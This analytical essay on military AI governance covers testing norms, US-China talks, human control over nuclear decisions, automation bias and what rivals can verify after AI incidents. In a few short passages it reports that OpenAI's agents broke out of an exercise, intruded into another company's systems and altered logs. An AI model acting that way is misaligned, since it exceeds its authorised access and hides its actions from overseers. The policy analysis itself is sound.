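| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | A warning that adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
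| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life, and monitoring of systems that keep learning | Yes, as its author | No | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions | Testing as one stage in a system's life, with international law applying throughout | Yes | Yes | No |
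| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Risk assessments and confidence-building measures | Yes | No | No |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | Robust testing, risk assessments and training | No | No | No |

The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña texts come from a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The United States and China both signed the Hague text, only the United States signed the Seoul text, and neither signed the A Coruña text. The demands had become somewhat more specific by then. Under the A Coruña text, states were also to share information about how they oversee military AI where their security allowed it, which is close to what a testing norm would need.

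The Political Declaration has the most useful clause on testing. States that endorse it agree to test military AI for clearly defined uses, and to make sure that systems that keep learning in service have not lost their safety features. These standards are sensible, but a state can endorse them without disclosing anything. The declaration dates from the Biden administration, and it is unclear how much weight the current administration gives it. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which helps explain why his government is not on the A Coruña list.

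China gives different reasons for staying outside. It has argued since at least 2021 that powerful states should not use AI to seek absolute military superiority, and it prefers rules made through the United Nations to those drafted by the United States and its allies. Its position is still compatible with testing. In a 2021 paper on military AI, the Chinese government called on states to make the technology safer and more reliable and to get better at assessing its risks. Chinese and American officers could agree on most of a short list of testing principles if neither side had to sign the other's document.

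Russia and North Korea cast the two votes against the 2024 resolution. Russian diplomats have argued that existing international law is sufficient and that a new process would compete with the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those talks suit Russia because decisions need consensus, so any member can block a result. They also leave out software that only gives advice, because their mandate concerns weapons.

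In 2025 the General Assembly called for three days of informal exchanges on military AI, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. The exchanges were for discussion only, but all member states could attend, so governments that import military AI could ask what tests the sellers had run. A buyer may learn more by requiring this information in its contract. If several buyers demanded the same test records, exporters would have to produce them, and some of the testing methods would become common practice without a treaty.

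### The exchange planned between Washington and Beijing

The most direct opening between rivals came on 10 November 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The exchange is part of the two countries' new AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) both carry the quoted words.

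Bessent was speaking of advanced models in general and did not mention weapons. Companies develop and release these models, and their testers mostly check whether a model will help someone build a bioweapon or break into computers, or will escape its operators' control. Some of this testing would apply to military systems. Methods for detecting when an agent leaves its assigned network could be used on a military agent, and a method for measuring how often a chatbot invents facts also works for one used by intelligence analysts. But such testing would help very little with an autonomous boat that misreads radar in the rain.

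Militaries often use a model long after its release, with their own instructions and secret data, which a test before release cannot cover. The two sides could still use invented examples to discuss how to retest a model after someone changes its instructions or connects it to new data. This would be useful to both militaries, and neither would have to name a system.

There is little trust even on the civilian side. Ten days after that speech, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An official who believes that has reason to want China to test its models more carefully, but also to give Chinese developers as little help as possible. Methods for measuring whether a model can attack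 computer networks would be the hardest to exchange, because developers can also use a good test of that ability to train models in it.

Two rival governments could start by agreeing on what a test report should contain, such as the model version, the number of trials, the conditions and the failures found. Each could then test the same publicly available model and fill in a report. If their results differed, the testers could work together to find out why. The governments could add harder topics later. A military version of the report could leave out the failures and still record that a trial took place, who approved the system and when it must be tested again.

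## What do declarations of human control over nuclear and other military decisions commit states to?

A government may want people to make some decisions even if an AI system performs well in tests. Since 2022, several nuclear powers have promised this for decisions about nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, an American official said that China and the United States had agreed to do the same for other military decisions. Some of these promises would let machines do much more than others would, though they sound alike.

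### The promises made since 2022

In a joint paper submitted to a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in July 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in every action critical to informing or executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise therefore extends to the warning systems and staff analysis that inform a leader's decision, and to the crews who carry it out by launching the missiles.

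The US Defense Department made a nearly identical promise that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) quotes the review's pledge of a "human in the loop", which also covers a president's decision to stop using nuclear weapons. The United States also put the idea in its Political Declaration on military AI, as the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* notes, but left it out of the revised version that other states endorsed in November 2023.

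In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the promise made by the three Western governments. China agreed to part of it on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) starts from this statement to discuss the risks that such wording leaves open. The statement covers the decision, but not the information that leads to it or the launch that follows. But the United States and China each published the sentence in their own summaries of the meeting, so neither can easily dispute the wording.

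In December 2024, Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no penalty attached, and it concerns carrying out such decisions more than warning of an attack. A stricter 2023 bill would have denied funding to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. Members of Congress have since drafted broader rules for military AI. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation supports one such proposal, by Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, because the group wants the law, rather than the Pentagon or AI companies, to set the limits.

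In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on AI in the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. It called on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and to publish policies to that effect. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia both voted against. Their votes are weak evidence that either government wants machines to decide on nuclear war, since a state can share the resolution's aim and still refuse to let the General Assembly set its nuclear doctrine. The American vote was still awkward, because the United States had asked other states to make much the same promise eighteen months earlier.

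### Russia and the Perimeter system

Russia has not made any of these promises. Horowitz names France, China, Britain and the United States as the states that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Russian doctrine, which President Putin updated in November 2024, gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not address what software may do before or after he decides.

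Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system often called "Dead Hand", built in case an American strike killed the leadership. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, Perimeter would respond to signs of a nuclear attack by notifying the General Staff and waiting for an answer. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that it was still in service. In July 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by ordering two American submarines to move.

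Russia's Perimeter system predates modern AI, but it is a good test of the promises. Under the Biden-Xi wording, Russia could argue that it keeps human control, because leaders switch the system on beforehand and an officer remains at the end of the launch chain. Perimeter would be much harder to reconcile with the 2022 wording, because a machine determines whether an attack has happened and whether the leadership is still alive. That may be one reason Moscow has not joined, though its hostility to the three Western governments would be enough to explain it.

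Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether an alarm was real. Automating a late step in the launch process can therefore relieve pressure on the people who act earlier, and a simple rule against machines does not account for this effect.

A person would order the release of Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone, but commanders might then have no way to recall it. Horowitz notes that in theory the drone could wait near an enemy coast for years. Putin described it in 2018, and in October 2025 he said that Russia had tested it.

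### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and described the agreement in three ways within a few minutes. He used "SI", Trump's term for AI. The table lists Bessent's words, as quoted in the Reuters report in The Straits Times, alongside Trump's own remark and the Chinese account from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

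| Speaker | Words | What they would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision in which AI has a part |
| Bessent | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only |
| Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the start of a major operation |
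| Xi, as Xinhua reports him | AI "always remains under human control" | All AI, civilian and military, with no mention of force |
| Trump | "some joint guardrails" | Unspecified |

Bessent can hardly have meant his broadest version literally. Both navies have guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly, and neither is likely to give them up. The narrower versions depend on what counts as "major". An autonomous patrol boat that fires one burst at a foreign ship has not launched a major operation, but the burst could lead to one. The understanding may therefore not cover the most likely accidents.

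"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who receives a copy of the order is involved.

Xinhua presents Xi's sentence, in a passage about guarding against AI safety risks, as something the two countries should do, and does not report an agreement on military decisions. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control, so Beijing may well accept something like Bessent's version. Unlike in 2024, however, the two governments did not publish a shared sentence. Trump told NBC that some minimal guardrails would be a good thing, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave reporters no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.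 More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Trump, Xi and Putin also met on 19 November and issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. Its four points cover UN reform, refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI. Adding the 2024 sentence on human control would have committed Russia to it for the first time, and the planned dialogue gives the three governments another chance to agree on it.

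### Which steps may a machine perform?

According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding and directing the forces. Leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, but under launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, they may have only minutes. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less.

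The table applies the two main promises to each step on that path, from the first sensor to the launch. Neither text defines its terms, so government lawyers could dispute several of the entries.

| Step | What AI might do | 2022 promise (informing, deciding, executing) | 2024 promise (deciding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out the heat of a rocket from glare and fires | Kept if people can check the result | Kept |
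| Assessment | Combine satellite and radar data into a probability of attack | Kept if officers judge the evidence themselves | Kept |
| Warning | Alert the leader directly, with no officer in between | Broken | Probably kept |
| Advice | Rank the possible responses and recommend one | Kept if staff can check and change the advice | Kept |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Broken | Broken |
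| Transmission | Encode the order and send it to the forces | Kept if a person starts it | Kept |
| Launch | Fire the missiles with no crew | Broken | Probably kept |

Under the 2024 wording, a state could automate every step except the decision itself. The leader would then decide based on a warning that nobody had examined. Some of this automation already exists, since American launch orders have long travelled automatically once a person activates them.

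Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that AI could improve early warning and so reduce nuclear risk, provided that people do not surrender their judgement to it. Horowitz adds that software that recognised a launch faster would give a leader more time to think. A promise to keep AI out of every step of a nuclear decision would give up these benefits.

Using AI this way is dangerous partly because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system detects 99 out of 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is

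(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

Suppose a warning system gives false alarms so rarely that an officer might serve a whole career without seeing one. In calm times, when an attack is very unlikely, about 99 in 100 of its alarms would still be false. In a severe crisis, if the chance of an attack on a given day were one in 1,000, about 91% of its alarms would be real. The system is equally accurate in both cases, so the person on duty has to use political judgement to tell them apart. Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the false Soviet alarm of 1983, later said that he doubted the Americans would start a war with only a handful of missiles.

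American warning officers also look for agreement between two kinds of sensor, usually heat-sensing satellites and ground radars, before treating an alarm as credible. If a single AI model processed the data from both, one error in the model could make the two appear to agree. The officers would still be in the loop but would have lost the independent check.

### When a person decides in form only

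Psychologists have studied how people behave in that position. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always right. Half the students also had a computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but it occasionally missed an event or gave bad advice. When it missed an event, its users responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the students without an aid. When it gave bad advice, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

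Experts made similar mistakes. In a simulator study of 25 airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues (1998) displayed a false engine-fire message while the other instruments gave no sign of fire. The pilots who received the message shut down the engine, and about two-thirds of them later remembered at least one supporting sign that had not been there. An officer with a similar false memory could sincerely tell an inquiry that he had checked the machine.

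In a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If this holds for soldiers, a short course on a new system could lead them to rely on it too much.

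None of these people was deciding about nuclear war, and the two cockpit studies are more than 25 years old. Warning officers train for years and know that their systems have produced false alarms. Petrov famously doubted an alarm from a new satellite system, but he was one man, and an officer whose AI had never failed in his experience would have less reason for doubt. Horowitz expects over-reliance to be most dangerous in a technology's early "hype period", when people think it works better than it does, and thinks users may later trust it too little.

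Militaries can reduce over-reliance on automated advice through training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A nuclear force could train its officers in a similar way by feeding false attack warnings into its training system, as long as it kept them out of the live one, which American officers failed to do in 1979.

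Other researchers think the final approval gets too much attention. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that when an AI asks a person to approve or veto a strike, it is far too late, because the software has already chosen what to look at and which options to show. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, likewise questions how much a human in the loop guarantees when people hand their thinking to machines. IAPS, a US think tank, calls for clear human accountability, better training and purchasing standards for decision-support systems. Its memo *AI Decision Support Systems* says these systems can cause mistaken targeting or escalation even where a person remains formally in control. The false report about the Chinese ship fits this description, because people were making decisions about a supposed fact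 that a chatbot had supplied.

### The red lines that Sisson and Jiang proposed

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Brookings published more specific proposals in *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both took part in a long-running unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, wrote separate parts of it. Reuters summarised their proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, published in The Straits Times.

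Sisson wants only humans to have authority to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that neither side let AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

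These lines cover a danger that the earlier promises miss. Under the 2024 statement, a state that let an AI agent break into its rival's warning network would still comply as long as a person controlled the state's own nuclear weapons. The rival, whose screens had gone blank, might still conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. Such an accident is now plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke out of an exercise and into another company's systems in July 2026.

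Sisson's rule would allow a human to order the same attack, however, and the victim could not tell from its damaged network whether a person or a machine had started it. A ban on all attacks against nuclear command, by people or machines, would be easier to judge, because any confirmed attack would be a breach. It would also require states to give up more, since each side may want the option of such an attack in a war. Governments would have to decide whether the ban covers spying, because an intruder who only wants to read a network uses many of the same methods as one who plans to disable it.

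The word "start" is also ambiguous. If a commander tells a defensive AI to stop intruders by any available means, and a week later it disables a foreign server that turns out to carry military warnings, it is unclear whether the commander started the attack. A sensible rule would require a person to approve each target outside the state's own networks.

Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy. Their positions differ. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which lets officials decide what is appropriate in each case. China's 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons listed five features of unacceptable weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that no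 human takes part at any stage of the task. If only weapons with all five are unacceptable, almost any weapon with an off switch would be allowed.

The same dialogue has produced parallel American and Chinese glossaries, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* contains the American definitions. Negotiators can compare the two to see where they disagree, but this does not give them a common rule. Su and Chernavskikh (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, want governments to investigate how much human control is necessary and to set clear limits on the extent and type of AI in nuclear and related systems.

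A workable definition of human control would probably describe the conditions under which a person decides. That person should see some evidence that has not passed through the AI, have time to read it, know where the system tends to fail and be able to refuse without asking permission. A government could check this in its own forces' records. If one officer had approved 2,000 recommendations in a month, rejected none and spent four seconds on each, his control would be a formality. The government would probably not show these records to a rival, but it would know whether it was keeping its promise.

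Neither government has publicly endorsed the two experts' proposals. Reuters notes that both are wary of measures that could slow their own technology. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the 2024 statement an important point of agreement, but said both countries showed signs of using AI more deeply in nuclear and related systems.

### Is a promise empty if nobody can check it?

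When a state promises human control over military decisions, its rivals cannot see whether an officer read the evidence or only pressed a key. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* includes the difficulty of verification among its five principles for AI in nuclear forces, alongside meaningful human control. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from cep, argues that accountability for military AI needs commitments that other countries can verify. On this view, a government can make the promise without giving anything up and break it in secret, so a rival learns nothing from it.

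Defenders reply first that the promises shape rules at home. An official who proposed an uncrewed nuclear bomber would have to explain why the United States should abandon a position it had announced to the world. The American record gives this argument only modest support. In 2016 the Air Force said it wanted a crew in its B-21 bomber, partly because of the plane's nuclear mission, and the three governments presented the 2022 promise as existing policy. Writing down existing policy can still matter later, when other officials feel more pressure to automate. But cep points to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over safety limits on the company's models as a sign that the department treats accountability as a burden on operations.

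A promise of human control also gives people a standard for assigning blame. In a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Naming a responsible officer may therefore improve decisions as well as assign fault, but it can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled. Blame between governments requires an agreed text, which the Shenzhen understanding lacks. If an American system acted alone in a small clash, Beijing could cite Bessent's "any military decisions" to claim a breach, and Washington could cite his "major" to deny it.

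The third reply, that states give up little by keeping the promise, is the strongest. Most leaders want control over nuclear weapons for their own reasons, and a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake threatens its owner as much as anyone. In Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating is tempting when the gain from it is large, and here the gain is usually small. A rival can therefore believe the promise without trusting the government that makes it, but for the same reason the promise may not change much.

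But the gain is larger for some states. Horowitz argues that governments are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces when they are confident they could strike back after an attack. A government that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first hour has a motive to automate, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. North Korea adopted a law in September 2022 under which its forces are to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would do this. American presidents give up fairly little by promising human control because their submarines at sea would survive a first strike. China's promise may matter more, since its forces have been smaller and more vulnerable. The Pentagon also believes that China is moving toward launching on warning, which would leave Xi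 or his successor only minutes to question a warning.

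## What can partial transparency achieve when nobody can check the software?

Rivals who keep their software closed can still tell each other a good deal, as the promises of human control show. A drone that fires by mistake, an exercise that a neighbour takes for an invasion and a real invasion can look much the same for the first few hours, but sharing information helps far more in some of these cases than in others.

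### Accidents, misreadings and planned attacks

In an accident, an AI system does something its government did not order. In a misreading, a government deliberately does something, such as sending out sixty boats or raising an alert, and a rival mistakes it for the start of an attack. In a planned attack, the rival's fears are correct, and any reassurance from the attacker is meant to deceive.

Sharing information can't stop software from failing, but it can affect how the other government responds. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on bargaining shaped American thinking about nuclear war, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He concluded that governments have to both prevent accidents and constrain the decisions that follow them.

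During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the island. Robert Jervis (1991), in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, describes this as the incident that convinced President Kennedy that the crisis was too dangerous to let continue. Americans learned much later that a local Soviet officer had acted against Moscow's wishes. A message explaining this at the time would have been true and in both sides' interest, but Kennedy could not have confirmed it. A government whose autonomous boat fired without orders would have the same trouble proving that it had not ordered the attack.

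Sharing information helps most when one government has misjudged another, because the misjudged government wants the truth to come out. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960) uses missile numbers as an example. Suppose each of two rivals has 100 missiles and feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many. If they can count each other's missiles, both can stop at 100. If neither can count, and each assumes the other has four times its real number, each thinks it faces 400 missiles and builds up to 200. Each then thinks it faces 800 and builds up to 400, although neither wanted to get ahead.

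Something similar could happen with AI if each military assumes that the other's machines already act without waiting for officers, and removes its own officers from decisions to keep up. A government whose officers still take ten minutes over such decisions would gain by convincing its rival that they do. Schelling thought the Soviet Union might likewise prefer Americans to know the truth about its missiles, since an exaggerated estimate could set off an expensive American build-up. But Moscow had to find evidence that Americans would believe and that did not show them where to aim. Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian scholar who later became foreign minister, set out a framework for confidence-building measures in 1983. He saw their purpose as communicating credible evidence that a feared threat is absent.

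Disclosing information does not weaken an attacker's wish to attack. Jervis argues that wars come mostly from conflicts of political interest, such as rival claims to territory, which arms control can't settle. He finds it hard to name even one inadvertent war, meaning one that both sides would have preferred to undo just after it started. If he is right, confidence-building measures address a rare cause of war. But he makes a partial exception for enormously destructive wars. Few leaders would choose a nuclear war for gain, so one would most likely start because a leader believed that war was coming anyway and that it was better to strike first. That belief could be mistaken, so confidence-building measures may matter more between nuclear powers than the history of war suggests.

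These measures can also make an attack somewhat harder to hide. *Building Confidence and Security in Europe*, a RAND study by Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues (1986), examined the package that NATO countries proposed at the European disarmament conference in January 1984. It found three core aims in Western statements about such measures: discouraging governments from using threats of force for political intimidation, reducing misunderstanding, and making surprise attack less likely. Requiring advance notice of exercises helps with the last aim if a neighbour can see that an exercise has outlasted its announced end date, as in Belarus in February 2022. Information helps least against intimidation, because the side making the threat, such as a pilot flying low over a ship, already wants to be understood.

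Horowitz calls confidence-building measures "not a panacea". He uses a similarly limited idea of stability, in which war can still happen, but only when somebody deliberately chooses it.

Confidence-building measures do not require rivals to trust each other. The Western governments that proposed them at Helsinki did not trust the Warsaw Pact. Schelling thought that two governments could reach an understanding more easily if both openly acknowledged their distrust. He admired ancient rulers who hated each other and drank wine from the same glass, which reassured a guest because a host who had poisoned the wine would not have wanted to drink it.

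### How far should an apology change a rival's mind?

The same test applies to a message after an AI incident. Suppose AI agents have broken into a port's computers, and the port's government thinks there is a 50% chance that the other government did it on purpose. The other government then sends a message expressing regret and calling the intrusion an accident. An innocent government would send such a message 90% of the time, and a guilty one 60% of the time, because expressing regret is easy. These numbers are invented.

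Imagine 200 such intrusions, 100 of them deliberate and 100 accidental. The victims receive 60 messages from guilty governments and 90 from innocent ones, so 60 of the 150 messages, or 40%, are lies. In general, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate after a message arrives is

(s × g) / (s × g + (1 − s) × i)

Here s is the victim's suspicion beforehand, g is the chance that a guilty government sends the message, and i is the chance that an innocent one does. For the bare message of regret, this gives

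(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

Now suppose the message also contains details that match the victim's own logs, such as the addresses the agents used and the programs they left behind. An innocent government would manage this 80% of the time, and a guilty one would do it only 10% of the time. The victim's suspicion falls much further:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11

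The detailed message is far more convincing than the bare one, even though an innocent government is slightly less likely to send it. How convincing a message is depends on how much harder it is for a liar to send than for an honest government. If both would send it equally often, then however sincere it sounds, it gives the recipient no reason to change its view.

The difference could decide whether the victim retaliates. Suppose its leaders think that leaving a deliberate attack unanswered would be twice as bad as retaliating for an accident. They should retaliate if they think the chance that the attack was deliberate is above one in three. Their estimate stays above one in three after the bare message but falls well below it after the detailed one.

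The result also depends on how suspicious the victim was to begin with.

| Suspicion beforehand | After a bare message | After a detailed message | If no detailed message comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (calm relations) | 7% | 1% | 33% |
| 50% | 40% | 11% | 82% |
| 90% (severe crisis) | 86% | 53% | 98% |

In a severe crisis, then, even the detailed message leaves these leaders' suspicion above one in three, so they need other evidence. The accused government could, for example, promise to keep its aircraft carrier away from the coast that weekend, which the victim can check by radar. If an innocent government would keep the promise 90% of the time and a guilty one 30%, seeing it kept lowers suspicion from 53% to about 27%. This calculation assumes the message and the kept promise are independent evidence, but an attacker who expected to need an alibi might arrange both.

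Silence sharply raises suspicion only when an innocent government would probably have replied by then. Investigations can take time. OpenAI, for example, needed more than a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If an innocent government has only a 20% chance of sending a detailed message within the first day, a day of silence raises the victim's suspicion from 50% to just 53%. Leaders would be making a serious mistake if they took early silence for guilt.

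The weakest assumption in the example is that a guilty government would send the detailed message only 10% of the time. An attacker knows which addresses it used, so a list that matches the victim's logs proves that the sender knows what happened, but not that it was an accident. A spy agency that wanted to stay inside the port's network would lose its hidden programs by sending an accurate list. But an attacker that only wanted to stop the cranes for a day has already succeeded and loses little by sending one. If a guilty government would send the detailed message half the time, the victim's suspicion falls only to 38%, barely lower than after a bare apology. Detailed messages are therefore better evidence against spying than against sabotage.

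Shoker and colleagues suggest that a state may also be more believable when it blames an accident on a weakness in its system if it has already disclosed that weakness. A state using this excuse to hide a deliberate attack would have had to prepare it months in advance and tell its enemies about a flaw they could exploit. A patient attacker might still do so, particularly if the flaw were in a system it no longer used. Secrecy will also usually limit states to disclosing general kinds of failure, which give a later explanation less support.

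### What a rival can check from outside

States reassure each other mostly through claims the other side can check, because lying about those is hard. In a 2013 report, which Puscas summarises in her paper for UNIDIR, a group of UN experts on space security divided confidence-building measures into those about capabilities and those about behaviour. When the capability is software, rivals can check behaviour much more easily than the software itself.

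| What a rival can check | How | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct at sea and in the air | Radar, cameras and reports from its own crews | Whether a person or a program chose the manoeuvre |
| Exercises | Satellites and ships nearby | What the software was allowed to do |
| An intrusion into its own networks | Its own logs | Who ordered the intrusion, and what the intruder erased |
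| Published rules | Comparing them with manuals, budgets and military journals | Whether units follow them |
| Leaks | Journalists, defectors and spies | Whether the case is typical, or whether someone planted the story |

Each of these sources is stronger when another supports it. A navy would find it hard to deny that its boats came close to a foreign ship if the ship had video and a satellite had photographed the boats' course. Logs are the least dependable item in the table, because intruders can alter them, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

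Leaks give Beijing more information than they give Washington. Beijing could read about the false report on the Chinese ship in the American press, but Washington is unlikely to learn of a similar Chinese mistake from a Chinese newspaper. Schelling saw the same imbalance in 1960, when he thought that the Soviets might already know most of what they needed to know about American forces, while Americans knew much less about theirs. A government that already learns a lot without giving anything in return has less reason to disclose its own information in exchange for more. Schelling's general remedy for measures that favor one side was to combine several in one package, so that their biases would tend to cancel out. Washington could, for example, offer fuller notice of its exercises near China in return for Chinese answers about how the Chinese military reviews new weapons.

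Rules that a rival can check by watching do not always need a signed agreement. According to Schelling, American bombers on patrol stayed on their own side of certain lines, which the Soviets could presumably recognise and partly monitor. As far as he knew, nobody had communicated these rules in words, and the Americans simply kept to them, perhaps conspicuously.

Thomas Schelling argued that an unwritten limit has to be simple to be recognisable, and should follow an obvious boundary, such as a coastline or the difference between using nuclear weapons and not using them at all. Two rivals could converge on "no uncrewed craft beyond this line" in the same way, but not on a rule that a third of each fleet may steer itself, because neither could see whether the other was keeping it.

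### What stays hidden

The facts a rival would most like to know are harder to check. A drone boat may have several modes, including one in which it fires without approval, and a crew can switch modes without any visible change to the boat, so years of good behaviour in peacetime show almost nothing about the mode its owner would choose in a war.

Outsiders can occasionally catch a false claim that a person approved an attack. If an uncrewed boat returns fire a tenth of a second after someone shoots at it, no officer on shore approved the shot, since people can't react that fast. But if it waits twenty seconds, a rival can't tell whether an officer approved, because the owner could have programmed the delay.

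A rival also can't see a system's real threshold for action. Suppose a program labels an approaching aircraft hostile when it is at least 90% sure, and a worried commander lowers the threshold to 70% during a crisis. The radar, the ships and the published doctrine stay the same. The rival would find out only if the program labelled one of its aircraft hostile at 75%, and by then it might already have lost the aircraft. Governments also have thresholds they never write down, such as how much damage to a satellite their leaders would tolerate, and these can change within a day.

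Outsiders cannot see how much attention an officer gives each recommendation. Even people inside the same military may not know, as the story of the false report on the Chinese ship suggests. Shoker and colleagues observe that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no agreed rules that others could use to name and shame the liar.

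Hidden settings also weaken reciprocity, which can sustain an agreement without inspectors. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement or a right of inspection. He thought both had probably refrained, except perhaps from tests that were easy to disguise, because each expected the other to resume if it tested. The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States knew at once and soon resumed its own tests.

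If a navy secretly allowed its boats to fire without approval, its rival would see no sign of the change and could not respond in kind. The rival might also suspect a change that never happened and lift its own restrictions. A promise to restrict a hidden setting therefore lacks the threat of retaliation that helps enforce a promise about visible conduct.

States can sometimes replace a promise about hidden software settings with one about something more visible. For example, they could agree to carry nuclear weapons only on crewed bombers and ships. This rule would not show who makes decisions aboard, but a cockpit is easier to recognise than a software setting. No similar substitute seems to exist for software that advises commanders.

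### Do the measures make governments careless?

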